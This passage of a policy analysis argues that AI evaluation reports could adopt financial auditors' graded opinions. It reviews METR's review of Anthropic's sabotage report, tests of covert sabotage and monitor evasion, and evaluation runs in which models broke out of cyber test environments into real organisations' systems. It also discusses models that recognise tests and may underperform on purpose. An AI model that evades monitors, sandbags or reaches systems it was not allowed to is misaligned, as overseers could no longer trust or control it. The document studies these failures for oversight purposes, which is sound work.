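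Two other answers concerned flawed tests. In the first, Subversion Strategy, the model tries to keep its misbehavior rare enough that testers never notice it. Anthropic says in its report that it had failed to bring out the model's real ability and had no confidence in the results, but the passage gives no score. When METR asked about the score, Anthropic replied that it was low. METR then dropped its objection, although a low score on a test that failed to measure the model's ability is not evidence that the ability is low.

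The second, SHADE-Arena, measures how often a model can complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic reported a success rate of 18%, then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more suspicious that the other experiments had undetected problems. Auditors reason the same way when one faulty record makes them doubt the system that produced it.

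Anthropic could also veto METR's review. It used its right to redact once, when METR reworded a minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR says the lost detail did not affect its main conclusions. Anthropic revised its own report after reading METR's draft, much as directors may respond to an auditor's proposed wording. But directors cannot block a qualified opinion just because they dislike it. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. As long as a developer has a veto, readers of a favourable review cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

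### The cyber evaluations that Anthropic halted

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then examined 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six of them its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

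The models had been attempting hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the first day of its search, and announced this a week later.

By 31 August Anthropic had restarted its internal cyber evaluations and the external ones on unreleased models. In its August post, Anthropic says it had asked outside testers to adopt new practices: normally testing without internet access, checking the configuration before each evaluation, stating which targets are in bounds and monitoring the model in real time. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the pause alongside a similar one at OpenAI.

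In an audit, a halt ordered by the audited company would count as a limit imposed by management and raise suspicion. Here the halt is weak evidence that Anthropic feared the results, because a developer with nothing to hide would also stop tests that had led to break-ins at real companies. Even so, some tests did not take place for a period.

Anthropic explains in detail why it stopped external testing, but neither post lists the evaluations it cancelled or postponed, names the unreleased models they would have covered, or gives the date external testing resumed. In a system card, the equivalent of an auditor's "Basis for Qualified Opinion" section would name the conclusion that the missing test was meant to support.

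If a developer cancels an outside cyber test and releases the model after only internal tests, readers also need to know why it canceled the test and whether any other test covered the same skills.

The incidents also raise doubts about tests that did run. In two of the three, the model looked for real targets after having trouble reaching the simulated one. If such a run is scored as a failure, the score may reflect a broken exercise instead of the model's ability, and so make the model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise is solvable.

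Six runs out of 141,006 are about 0.004%, far too few to change an average score. But Anthropic counted only the runs that led to a break-in. It gives no figure for any runs in which the target was unreachable and the model gave up.

### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

Developers also have to decide what to do when their tests do not show clearly how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Another, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

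Anthropic uses *rule-out* tests to show that a model is below a threshold. These tests require less ability than the threshold does, so a model that does badly on them is very unlikely to have reached it, but doing well doesn't establish whether a model has. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance for the AI R&D-4 threshold, so the tests could no longer show that it was below that threshold.

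Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on staff impressions and on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with near-term improvements to its tools. METR noted that five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

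Anthropic also wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". A model that crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold needs a particular level of security, which Anthropic already had in place, and a written case explaining how the company has reduced the risks from misaligned goals. Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic prepared a written case as a precaution, and this was the sabotage report that METR reviewed.

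A developer can act this way without believing that the model has crossed the threshold. If *p* is the probability that it has, extra safeguards are worthwhile when:

*p* × harm prevented > cost of the safeguards

Suppose the safeguards cost 1 million and would prevent 50 million of harm if the model had crossed the threshold. They are worthwhile whenever *p* is above 2%. A developer that puts the probability at 10% should add them, even though it is 90% confident they are unnecessary.

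"Cannot rule out" can therefore explain a decision. An auditor who issues a disclaimer describes what they know and leaves the decision to others, such as the SEC when it refuses a company's accounts. Extra safeguards can also reduce the harm from being wrong, whereas a disclaimer does not make the accounts more accurate.

Readers can learn little about the evidence from the phrase "could not rule out." A developer might write this about a dangerous capability when the model did very well on every rule-out test, or when all the tests crashed. The developer has some evidence of danger in the first case and no evidence either way in the second, but might add the same safeguards and publish the same sentence in both. An auditor who disclaims an opinion must at least explain why the evidence is missing.

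Using the phrase also does not commit a developer to a particular response. Anthropic said it had ruled out CBRN-4 less clearly than it would have liked, partly because it had limited access to information about who might build such weapons and what help they would need. It released the model under its existing level of protection and promised further work on its tests, safeguards and understanding of the threat.

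The rule also needs a threshold. Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its existing cyber tests could no longer track improvement. A perfect score shows that a model is at least as capable as the test can measure, but not how much more it can do. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber risk, so this gap triggered no required safeguard. The company said it would prioritize harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse.

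## Proposed formats for stating the limits of AI evaluations

When Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations, it decided for itself how much to tell readers about the tests that did not take place. Several research groups and public bodies have proposed formats that would leave less to the writer's discretion. The proposals differ in what a report must say when evidence was unavailable, and in whether they include a grade for cases where the evaluator could not reach a conclusion. A template from Carnegie Mellon University includes such a grade.

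### The Carnegie Mellon ratings

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outsider could assess an organisation's AI system at every stage, from the first idea to daily use. The assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built and used the system, and collects data, code and documents. She then fills in a rubric with 41 subcategories, such as technical feasibility and monitoring, scoring each from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading" once for the process and once for the outcome.

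From these scores she works out a rating for each of five stages and for the system as a whole, using a different scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation" |
| 2 | Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations |
| 3 | Adequate access and baseline met, but no evidence that the system meets best practice |
| 4 | Adequate access, and the system meets best practice |

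Kim and colleagues borrowed the language from financial auditing, and their lowest rating, 1, works somewhat like a disclaimer of opinion. But the threshold for giving it is far lower. If an assessor cannot rate one subcategory because she lacked access, the stage gets a 1, and so does the whole system. The rules do not ask her to judge whether the gap is material or pervasive, and they weight all subcategories equally.

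Suppose there is an independent 2% chance that the assessor will lack access to any given subcategory. The chance that she lacks access to at least one is:

1 − 0.98⁴¹ ≈ 0.56

More than half of all systems would then get the lowest rating, even though assessors could examine 98% of the subcategories on average. The Digital Services Act's rule for combining conclusions has the same weakness, except that under that rule a single failure determines the grade.

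The rules also conflict when the assessor cannot examine one stage and finds another clearly deficient. One rule gives the system a 1 for the unexamined stage, and the next gives it a 2 for the deficient one. If she applies them in the order listed, the system gets a 1 and the overall rating doesn't show the deficiency, though a reader could still find it in the stage ratings and the recommendations.

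### Early tests of the framework

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. One labelled business documents at a private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second.

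According to the interviews, the firm had built its tool largely because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. At the housing agency, a staff member who used the system wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance also gave their views after a ten-minute presentation. Most found the framework sound and expected it to be usable. Three thought that assessors could make errors, for example through inconsistent judgements. One said the framework was less applicable to general-purpose AI systems, the kind that system cards describe. Another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

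This evidence is modest, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited experts through their own contacts and referrals. They had also designed the rubric partly from interviews about the first system, so only the second system was a fresh test of it. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

The tests also provide little evidence about the overall ratings. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documents they needed to judge outcomes, and they noted that outsiders often struggle to obtain such material. If an assessor had access to none of it, the framework's rules would require her to rate both systems 1.

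### Missing evidence on a scale of quality

The Carnegie Mellon scale gives a system a 1 if the assessor could not tell whether it meets the baseline, and a 2 if it falls below the baseline. Suppose a hospital's booking system gets a 1 in 2026 because the supplier withheld its test results. If the supplier hands them over in 2027 and the assessor finds that the system is below the baseline, its rating rises to 2, even though the system hasn't changed and the finding is bad news for the hospital.

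One argument for giving missing evidence the lowest rating is that if refusing access earned a better rating than a bad finding, suppliers with poor systems would have a reason to refuse. But the incentive works only if readers treat a 1 as worse than a 2, and a supplier may find "inadequate access" easier to explain to customers than a documented failure. The low rating is also harsh on an organisation that wanted to cooperate but could not, perhaps because a bankrupt contractor held the records.

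Evidence can also be missing for reasons other than lack of access. Several teams in succession had worked on the housing system, and after staff turnover no one could explain parts of it. An evaluator may also have full access to a model and learn nothing because the model recognises the test, as Apollo Research found with Claude Opus 4.6. Such an evaluator cannot properly give a rating of 1, because her access was adequate, but she has no basis for choosing among the other three ratings.

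The template, *AI Assurance Report*, gives the assessor little help in explaining gaps in the evidence. Its scope section lists the people she interviewed and the material she reviewed, but has no field for what she asked for and did not receive, or why. A rating of 1 means, in effect, that she could not form an opinion, yet it appears under the heading "Opinion on the AI System", after the words "In our opinion". A supplier that refused every request and one that mislaid a single file could both receive a 1.

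A separate entry for whether the evidence is adequate would remove much of this confusion. METR partly does this when it rates the information in a developer's report separately from how much it agrees with the conclusions.

### Exclusions and reservations in a frontier AI audit

In their paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues would require the auditor to describe which categories of risk she assessed, which risks or types of information she excluded, and why she excluded each one. Reasons might include a shortage of resources, a risk that did not apply, or a company's refusal to grant access. She would also state the level of assurance, her overall conclusion, any reservations, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

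A reader could therefore learn that cyberattack skills were not evaluated, and whether the company had refused to allow the evaluation. With the Carnegie Mellon form, the assessor would have to add that explanation on her own initiative.

The auditor still has to decide how much an exclusion matters. The paper's sample conclusion is that the auditor agrees with the company that the risk from its models is currently low. Suppose she could not test the most capable model, which the company uses only internally. She could agree and list the missing test as a reservation, or decide that she has no basis for agreeing. ISA 705 requires auditors to make that choice by judging whether the possible effects are pervasive. Brundage and colleagues ask for reservations but do not say when a reservation should change the conclusion.

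The board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get only a standardised summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write this summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. An auditor could refuse to attest to a summary that did not mention a denial of access, but readers would be better protected if the rules required the summary to list every exclusion and the reason for it.

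### Assurance levels measure the depth of the work

The auditor must state which of the paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) applies. The levels differ in how long the audit lasts, how much non-public information the auditor sees, and what kinds of error or deception she could miss.

| Level | Typical duration | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Abilities that are hard to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
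| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Problems in areas she did not sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Evasion techniques entirely unknown to the people who designed the checks |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year and are not yet feasible.

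A deeper audit does not always reach a conclusion. An auditor might complete every planned step of a three-week AAL-1 audit and reach a favourable conclusion with no exceptions. Another might spend two years on a deeper AAL-3 audit and be unable to reach a conclusion about secret training runs because the company had lost its records of computer use.

The paper notes that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A high assurance level therefore does not mean that the safeguards are good, although a customer who sees "AAL-3" on the company's website could easily think it does.

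The levels could also hide a scope limitation. At AAL-2, an auditor would typically see samples of the company's training and testing logs. If the company agrees to provide them and later refuses, the auditor might relabel her work as AAL-1, where she would not normally expect the logs, and give a clean conclusion at that level. The label would be accurate, but readers would not learn about the refusal unless she also recorded it as an exclusion.

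### AEF-1 and the conditions for an evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to prevent some of these gaps before testing begins. Its AEF-1 standard sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). Brundage and colleagues say the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and constraints on publication. They recommend that independent watchdogs check published assessments against it.

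These conditions, like the access terms that management accepts before a financial audit, make it harder to present a later restriction as routine. But an evaluator may not know what access she needs until she sees how the model behaves. For example, if it appears to hide its abilities, she may need to examine its internal workings as well as its answers.

SecureBio, a member of the forum that helped develop AEF-1, tests AI models for biological risks before release. It says it assesses versions as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy, including the same tools and reasoning settings. The tested version may still differ from the deployed one. If the developer retrains the model after the tests, readers need to know what changed and whether the results still apply.

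Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each form of access, and they propose three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator can question the model but gets minimal information about how the developer built it. At AL2, the evaluator gets substantial information and a limited view of the model's internal workings. At AL3, the evaluator can examine the model fully. Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a form of access, and note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

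These levels would help readers judge how likely a test was to find a dangerous ability. Like the assurance levels, however, they describe the conditions of the work, so an evaluator with excellent (AL3) access could still get no result if its software crashed.

### Audit Cards and what existing reports omit

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, possible conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. The writer should also justify the methods and state the assumptions and limitations.

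Several of the questions would reveal missing evidence. The evaluator has to state which parts of the system she excluded, whether the developer restricted her access to any of them, and whether she had the time and resources to do everything she had planned. If she did not, she has to describe how the shortage limited the work.

To see how often evaluators already report this information, Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside testers. They scored each part of a report 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was minimal and 2 if it was comprehensive.

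| What the report describes | Reports with any information, out of 20 | Average score, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 | 1.30 |
| Access and resources | 7 | 0.35 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but usually in general terms. Only seven gave any information about the evaluators' access and resources, and none of these earned the top score for it. Readers of the other 13 could not tell, for example, how long the testers had. None of the reports stated what would make its findings out of date.

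The rules at the time gave evaluators little reason to do better. Only two of 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents required or recommended that evaluators disclose their access and resources. The sample is small, and the reports predate the models now in use. Some later reporting has been more explicit, such as Apollo's statement about Claude Opus 4.6.

The scores measure only how thoroughly someone reported. Staufer and colleagues explain that a report which openly stated and justified a complete lack of review would earn the full 2 points for that item. By the same logic, an evaluator who ran no useful tests could score well by carefully explaining why. The Carnegie Mellon scale has the opposite problem, because it can require an assessor who examined almost everything to give the lowest rating.

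### Recording the tests that evaluators planned

An evaluator can omit a failed test without making a false statement. If a report describes six cyber tests, readers cannot know there was a seventh unless someone published the test plan.

*PREP-Eval v1.0* addresses this with *pre-registration*, in which evaluators record their plan before they start. They then document and justify any departure from it, which makes selective reporting easier to detect. In the example, the plan would include the seventh test, so the evaluators would have to explain why it is missing from the results.

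Even with pre-registration, evaluators who expect trouble can write a vague plan or leave out the difficult test. They may also need to depart from the plan because they discover a new risk during the work, so a departure is not in itself a fault. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration but also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. The two aims are compatible if the report lists and explains the changes.

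### Reporting standards for individual tests

Some standards focus on single tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for the evaluations that developers include in their model reports. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) on chemical and biological risks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with this standard and argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests.

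The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted broader, voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models. It invited comments on the first public draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), until 31 March 2026. The draft described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge.

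The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* applies to all kinds of evaluations. It recommends that evaluators state at least the test's purpose and method, the model's version and settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. The institute describes this as consistent with the NIST draft and with the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

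The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which allows for the chance that similar questions would have produced a different score. It does not allow for questions that never ran. Suppose the software fails on 30 of the 100, and the model answers 58 of the other 70 correctly. The score is still 83%, and the interval widens only slightly, to between 72% and 90%. But on the full set of 100 questions the result could have been anything from 58 correct answers to 88:

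lowest = 58 + 0 = 58

highest = 58 + 30 = 88

How much the gap matters depends on why the software failed, as with the training environments that Anthropic's scan missed. The evaluator would need to report the number of failures and what she knows about their cause. The Canadian guidance calls for reporting limitations and possible sources of error, which would cover this case, but it has no specific rule for tests that did not run or for access that a developer refused.

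It also advises evaluators to withhold some details, such as questions about making weapons or methods for getting past a model's safeguards, and to describe instead how they created and checked the test. Otherwise, readers could mistake a result the evaluator kept secret for one that does not exist.

A gap in testing is easier to weigh when the report clearly states the evaluation's purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarises French advice that evaluators short of time, computing power or access should first work out which results matter to a decision. Evaluators who do this can explain which decision a missing test affects.

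These checklists mostly leave readers to judge how serious a gap is, an approach that American accountants rejected in 1949. Experts who spoke to Staufer and colleagues said that policymakers lack time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only at a high level. Such readers would struggle to work out how 30 missing questions affect a conclusion about safety.

### The formats compared

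STREAM and the NIST draft concern individual benchmarks, and AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluation itself. The table compares the four formats that address a whole report and includes ISA 705 for reference.

| Format | Are limits disclosed? | Are they explained? | Are they weighed for their effect on the conclusion? | Does a grade mean "we could not conclude"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA 705 | Yes | Yes, including why evidence is missing | Yes, by materiality and pervasiveness | Yes, a disclaimer of opinion |
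| Carnegie Mellon template | Partly, through a rating of 1 and a list of what the assessor reviewed | No field for the reason | No, because any gap in access leads to the lowest rating | Yes, but only for lack of access, and on the same scale as quality |
| Frontier AI audit report (Brundage and colleagues) | Yes, as exclusions | Yes, including any denial of access | Partly, through the auditor's reservations and reasoning | No, the levels grade the depth of the work |
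| Audit Cards | Yes, including restricted access and short resources | Yes, through questions about constraints | Partly, through guidance on interpreting the results | No, the survey's scores grade the reporting |
| Canadian guidance | Yes, as caveats, uncertainty and possible errors | In general terms, with no rule for tests that did not run | Partly, through advice on interpretation | No |

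## Whether AI evaluation reports need graded opinions

Most formats for AI evaluation reports ask evaluators to disclose gaps in their evidence, then leave readers to judge how much the gaps matter. Financial auditors make that judgement themselves and express it as one of a few fixed opinions. The case for AI evaluators doing the same rests on four premises:

1. A missing or uninformative test can change a decision about releasing a model.
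2. Readers easily mistake a limitation stated only in prose for a clean result.
3. Fixed grades with prescribed wording correct this better than prose does.
4. Evaluators can assign the grades consistently, and developers will not punish them for it.

This is a reconstruction of the case for graded opinions, not any one author's argument. It includes the invented examples below and the verdicts on them.

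### Who wants to borrow from financial auditing

Writers who favour borrowing from financial auditing mostly want to borrow its institutions. Brundage and colleagues would reuse auditors' rules on conflicts of interest, their ways of weighing evidence, and the separation between the company that prepares a statement and the outsider who checks it. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, considers the financial auditing system relatively effective. It drew several recommendations from public comments, including oversight boards similar to the PCAOB. An article supporting a bill called the FRONTIER Act expresses hope that independent verification of AI will become a trusted signal, as financial audits did (Fortune, 2026). The researcher David Manheim says that drawing on other fields is critical when designing audits for a new one, but stresses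 that AI brings new risks.

Other papers are more cautious. *Outsider Oversight* warns against a "naive move toward AI audits" that ignores auditors' independence, access and standards. In other fields, companies have compromised their auditors by choosing, paying or employing them. *Auditing of AI* (2024) cites Michael Power's description of financial auditing as a "ritual of verification", but argues that the ritual has some value because a regular and transparent procedure can build trust between parties with competing interests.

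ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, wants to recreate the "infrastructure of trust" around financial audits, but without financial auditors' range of opinions. Its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* instead uses criteria that a company either meets or does not.

### When a missing test matters

A missing test matters if its result could have changed what someone did. Drawing on their experience evaluating AI products at Microsoft, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) stress in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that different decisions need different evidence. One verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to restrict access, whatever the failure rate. A missing second chemistry test would then change little. But choosing between two versions of a product requires comparable results for both, so a missing test of one version could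 leave no basis for the choice.

Some tests could not change a decision even if they ran perfectly. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), there is a calculable rate of harm below which no benchmark of feasible size shifts belief towards safety. A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own, shows why. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model does something catastrophic in a fraction *h* of its uses, and a 90% chance that it never does. After *n* trials without a catastrophe, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

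0.1 × (1 − h)ⁿ ÷ (0.1 × (1 − h)ⁿ + 0.9)

If a dangerous model would fail once in 100 uses, 1,000 trials without a failure lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.0005%. If it would fail once in a million uses, the same trials lower that probability only to 9.99%. An evaluator who cannot run the trials therefore loses nearly conclusive evidence about the frequent failure, but almost none about the rare one. A developer worried about the rare failure needs another kind of evidence whether or not the trials take place.

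Somebody also has to act on the results. *AI auditing* (2024) notes that, unlike audits in more mature industries, AI audits seldom lead to recalls, redesigns, new company policies or regulation. People who don't act on a bad result won't act on a missing one either. But developers do sometimes respond to an uninformative test. Anthropic, for example, wrote its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 because its tests could no longer show that the model was below a threshold. The premise is sound for tests that could have changed a decision, if the decision-maker was willing to change it.

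### How readers take a stated limitation

Palia and colleagues use the term "illusion of evaluation" for the false assurance people get when they treat a result as proof of more than the test measured. In one of their examples, an AI security assistant accurately summarises the scans it ran but never examined some of the company's critical systems. A manager who read the summary could wrongly conclude that the whole network was secure.

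Two evaluations can also report the same result from very different records. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored how much of the information needed to reconstruct an AI agent's decisions had survived in existing records. Four sets of records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. This small demonstration by a single researcher shows that a reader cannot infer the quality of the evidence from the result.

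There is less evidence that readers misunderstand a stated limitation. Wirecard presented KPMG's failure to verify its revenue as confirmation, and Anthropic left Apollo Research's refusal to give an assessment out of its key findings. But both companies were summarising work about themselves, and Staufer and colleagues note that developers have a vested interest in favourable audit results. Investors seem to have understood KPMG's report well enough to sell Wirecard's shares, although it carried no grade.

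Palia and colleagues describe their paper as a synthesis of experience and literature rather than a systematic empirical study. A direct test would give two groups of readers the same evaluation report, add a grade for one group, and ask both how safe they think the model is. Until someone runs that test, the premise is more convincing for people who read only a summary than for specialists who read the footnotes.

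### What a fixed grade adds

An evaluator who has to choose from a short list of opinions has to tell the reader whether she reached a conclusion. Prescribed wording also makes it harder for her, or for a developer with a right to review the text, to soften the result.

The list needs at least one grade for inconclusive evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) concerns AI systems that check scientific claims against published papers. It argues that a system limited to "support" and "refute" risks misclassifying claims when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Its third verdict, "uncertain", applies only if relevant evidence exists but does not settle the matter. If no substantive evidence supports a claim, the verdict is "refute", because the burden of proof lies with the claim.

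Under that scheme, a developer's claim about cyber risk would get "refute" if nobody had tested it, and a claim about sabotage would get "uncertain" if the model had recognised that it was being tested. ISA 705 does not distinguish between absent and inconclusive evidence, and the auditor explains the cause under "Basis for Disclaimer of Opinion". The distinction would be useful for AI models, because a cancelled test may only need a new date, while a test that the model recognises needs a new design. But "refute" is a poor word for a claim that nobody has examined, because most readers would take it to mean the claim is false.

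ForHumanity's scheme, which has only two outcomes, raises the same problem. A company complies only if it satisfies every mandatory criterion and provides documentary evidence. This works well for duties such as having an ethics committee or keeping a risk assessment, but less well for a model's abilities, since a crashed cyber test is not evidence that the model can attack a power station.

Critics of grades can reply that labels discard detail. A missing hacking exercise and a missing review of the company's security could both lead to a qualified opinion, although they concern different dangers. Palia and colleagues similarly object to a single "safety score" because the same result may justify fixing a product but not releasing it.

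Under ISA 705, however, a grade comes with an explanation, so readers lose the detail only when someone quotes the grade alone. Even then, readers of a headline such as "evaluator disclaims opinion" still learn that the evaluator reached no conclusion, though not why. If a report describes its limitations only in prose and the developer leaves that paragraph out of its summary, readers of the summary won't know about the limitations at all.

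The more serious danger is that a favourable grade, an unmodified opinion, could reassure people about an AI model more than cautious prose would. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing: the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

It could also expose the evaluator to lawsuits. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of an auditor who issues an unqualified opinion on the safety of a self-driving car's AI before the car causes an accident. If auditors had to bear too much of the liability, very few would accept the work, so the paper suggests considering legal exemptions or insurance. Brundage and colleagues would limit reliance on old findings by attaching conditions to them and withdrawing them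 automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. Even with such conditions, the case for prescribed wording is stronger for opinions that warn readers than for unqualified ones.

### Measurements that make no claim

An evaluator who reports that a model solved 37 of 100 hacking exercises has made no claim about safety, so there is nothing to give an opinion on. Accountants write similar reports under IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), which covers *agreed-upon procedures*. The client and the accountant agree in advance exactly what the accountant will check. A charity might ask her to match 50 payments to receipts, and she might report that 47 matched. She gives no opinion or conclusion "in any form", and readers decide for themselves what the three unmatched payments mean.

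The IAASB adds some protections against misreading. The report's title must make clear what kind of report it is, and the report must warn that it may not suit another purpose. Another person must be able to verify each finding objectively. Before accepting the work, the accountant must expect to get the information she needs, and the client must acknowledge that the chosen procedures are appropriate. An AI evaluator who only measures things could adopt these rules without giving graded opinions.

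A score needs an opinion when someone uses it to support a claim. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) examines how system cards and risk reports turn benchmark results into claims about capability, release or remaining risk. If a developer cites the 37 solved exercises as proof that its model cannot meaningfully help an attacker, an outsider can grade that claim. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside reviews of another claim suited to grading, that a developer has followed its own published safety policy. The objection therefore limits where grades belong but does not rule them out.

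### An invented evaluation of four risks

Suppose a developer claims that its new model is below the company's danger thresholds in biology, cyber, AI research and loss of control (the model acting against its operators' wishes and evading their oversight). An outside evaluator agrees to review the claim and plans 33 tests.

| Area | Planned tests | What the tests involve |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 8 | Planning and correcting dangerous laboratory work |
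| Cyber | 10 | Attacking five simulated networks, with two tests on each |
| AI research | 6 | Completing long research and engineering tasks |
| Loss of control | 9 | Scenarios that give the model a chance to deceive or sabotage |

Suppose first that one of the five cyber environments, a simulated power station, is broken and its supplier cannot repair it before the report is due. The other 31 tests run properly, and all their results are below the thresholds.

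Following ISA 705, the evaluator looks for an alternative procedure. If another supplier has a comparable power station exercise, she can use it and give an unmodified opinion. If there is none, she considers what the gap could be hiding. The model might be much better at attacking industrial equipment than its other cyber results suggest. That would matter to anyone deciding whether to release it, but would not cast doubt on the biology results, for example. The possible effects are material but not pervasive, so the table in ISA 705 leads to a qualified opinion:

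> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of our inability to test attacks on industrial equipment, the evidence supports the developer's claim that the model is below its danger thresholds.

Now suppose that all 33 tests run, but the model recognises them as tests. Its good behaviour in the nine loss-of-control scenarios is then weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The doubt also extends to the 24 tests of dangerous skills, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly. The evaluator has no other way to measure those skills. Since the possible effects are not confined to one area, she disclaims an opinion:

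> We do not express an opinion on the developer's claim because the model recognised our tests and we could not obtain sufficient appropriate evidence.

The disclaimer is clearly right only if the doubt extends to the skill tests. The evaluator might be able to show that the model performed as well as it could on them, perhaps by training a copy to perform well and finding no improvement. Only the loss-of-control results would then be in doubt. She could give a qualified opinion because the gap affects one area out of four, or disclaim because a model that hides its intentions is unsafe even if its biology skills are weak. In IRBA's text of ISA 705, the criterion of being "fundamental to users' understanding" applies only to disclosures in the accounts, so an AI standard would have to specify whether some risks are fundamental in the same way.

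### Where the analogy strains

Financial statements have a fixed set of parts that add up to an agreed whole, but AI evaluations do not. The two missing power station tests are 6% of the 33 planned tests, but they represent 20% of the simulated networks and fall within an area that makes up 25% of the report. The evaluator could reduce the 6% by splitting other tests into smaller ones.

She could also have divided the risks differently. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. In that scheme, biology and cyber are both forms of misuse, and the invented report contains nothing on information security or social effects. Whether a gap is "confined" to one area therefore depends on how the risks are divided.

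The parts of a safety claim also combine differently from the parts of a balance sheet. A lender can subtract doubtful stock from a company's assets and use the rest. The developer's claim, however, is true only if the model is below every threshold. Suppose the evidence gives a 99% chance that this is so in each area, and the four chances are independent. The chance that the whole claim is true is:

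0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

If missing tests reduce the figure for cyber to 80%, the chance for the whole claim falls to:

0.99³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.78

A qualified opinion is still useful to a reader who cares mainly about biology, but someone deciding whether to release the model cannot as easily ignore the cyber risk.

AI evaluators also lack a materiality threshold. Financial auditors can start from a benchmark such as 5% of pre-tax profit and adjust it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes some of the ambiguity in AI auditing to the lack of a globally accepted idea of risk levels. Expected harm is a poor substitute where catastrophes are possible, because almost every gap would count as material. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $10 million.

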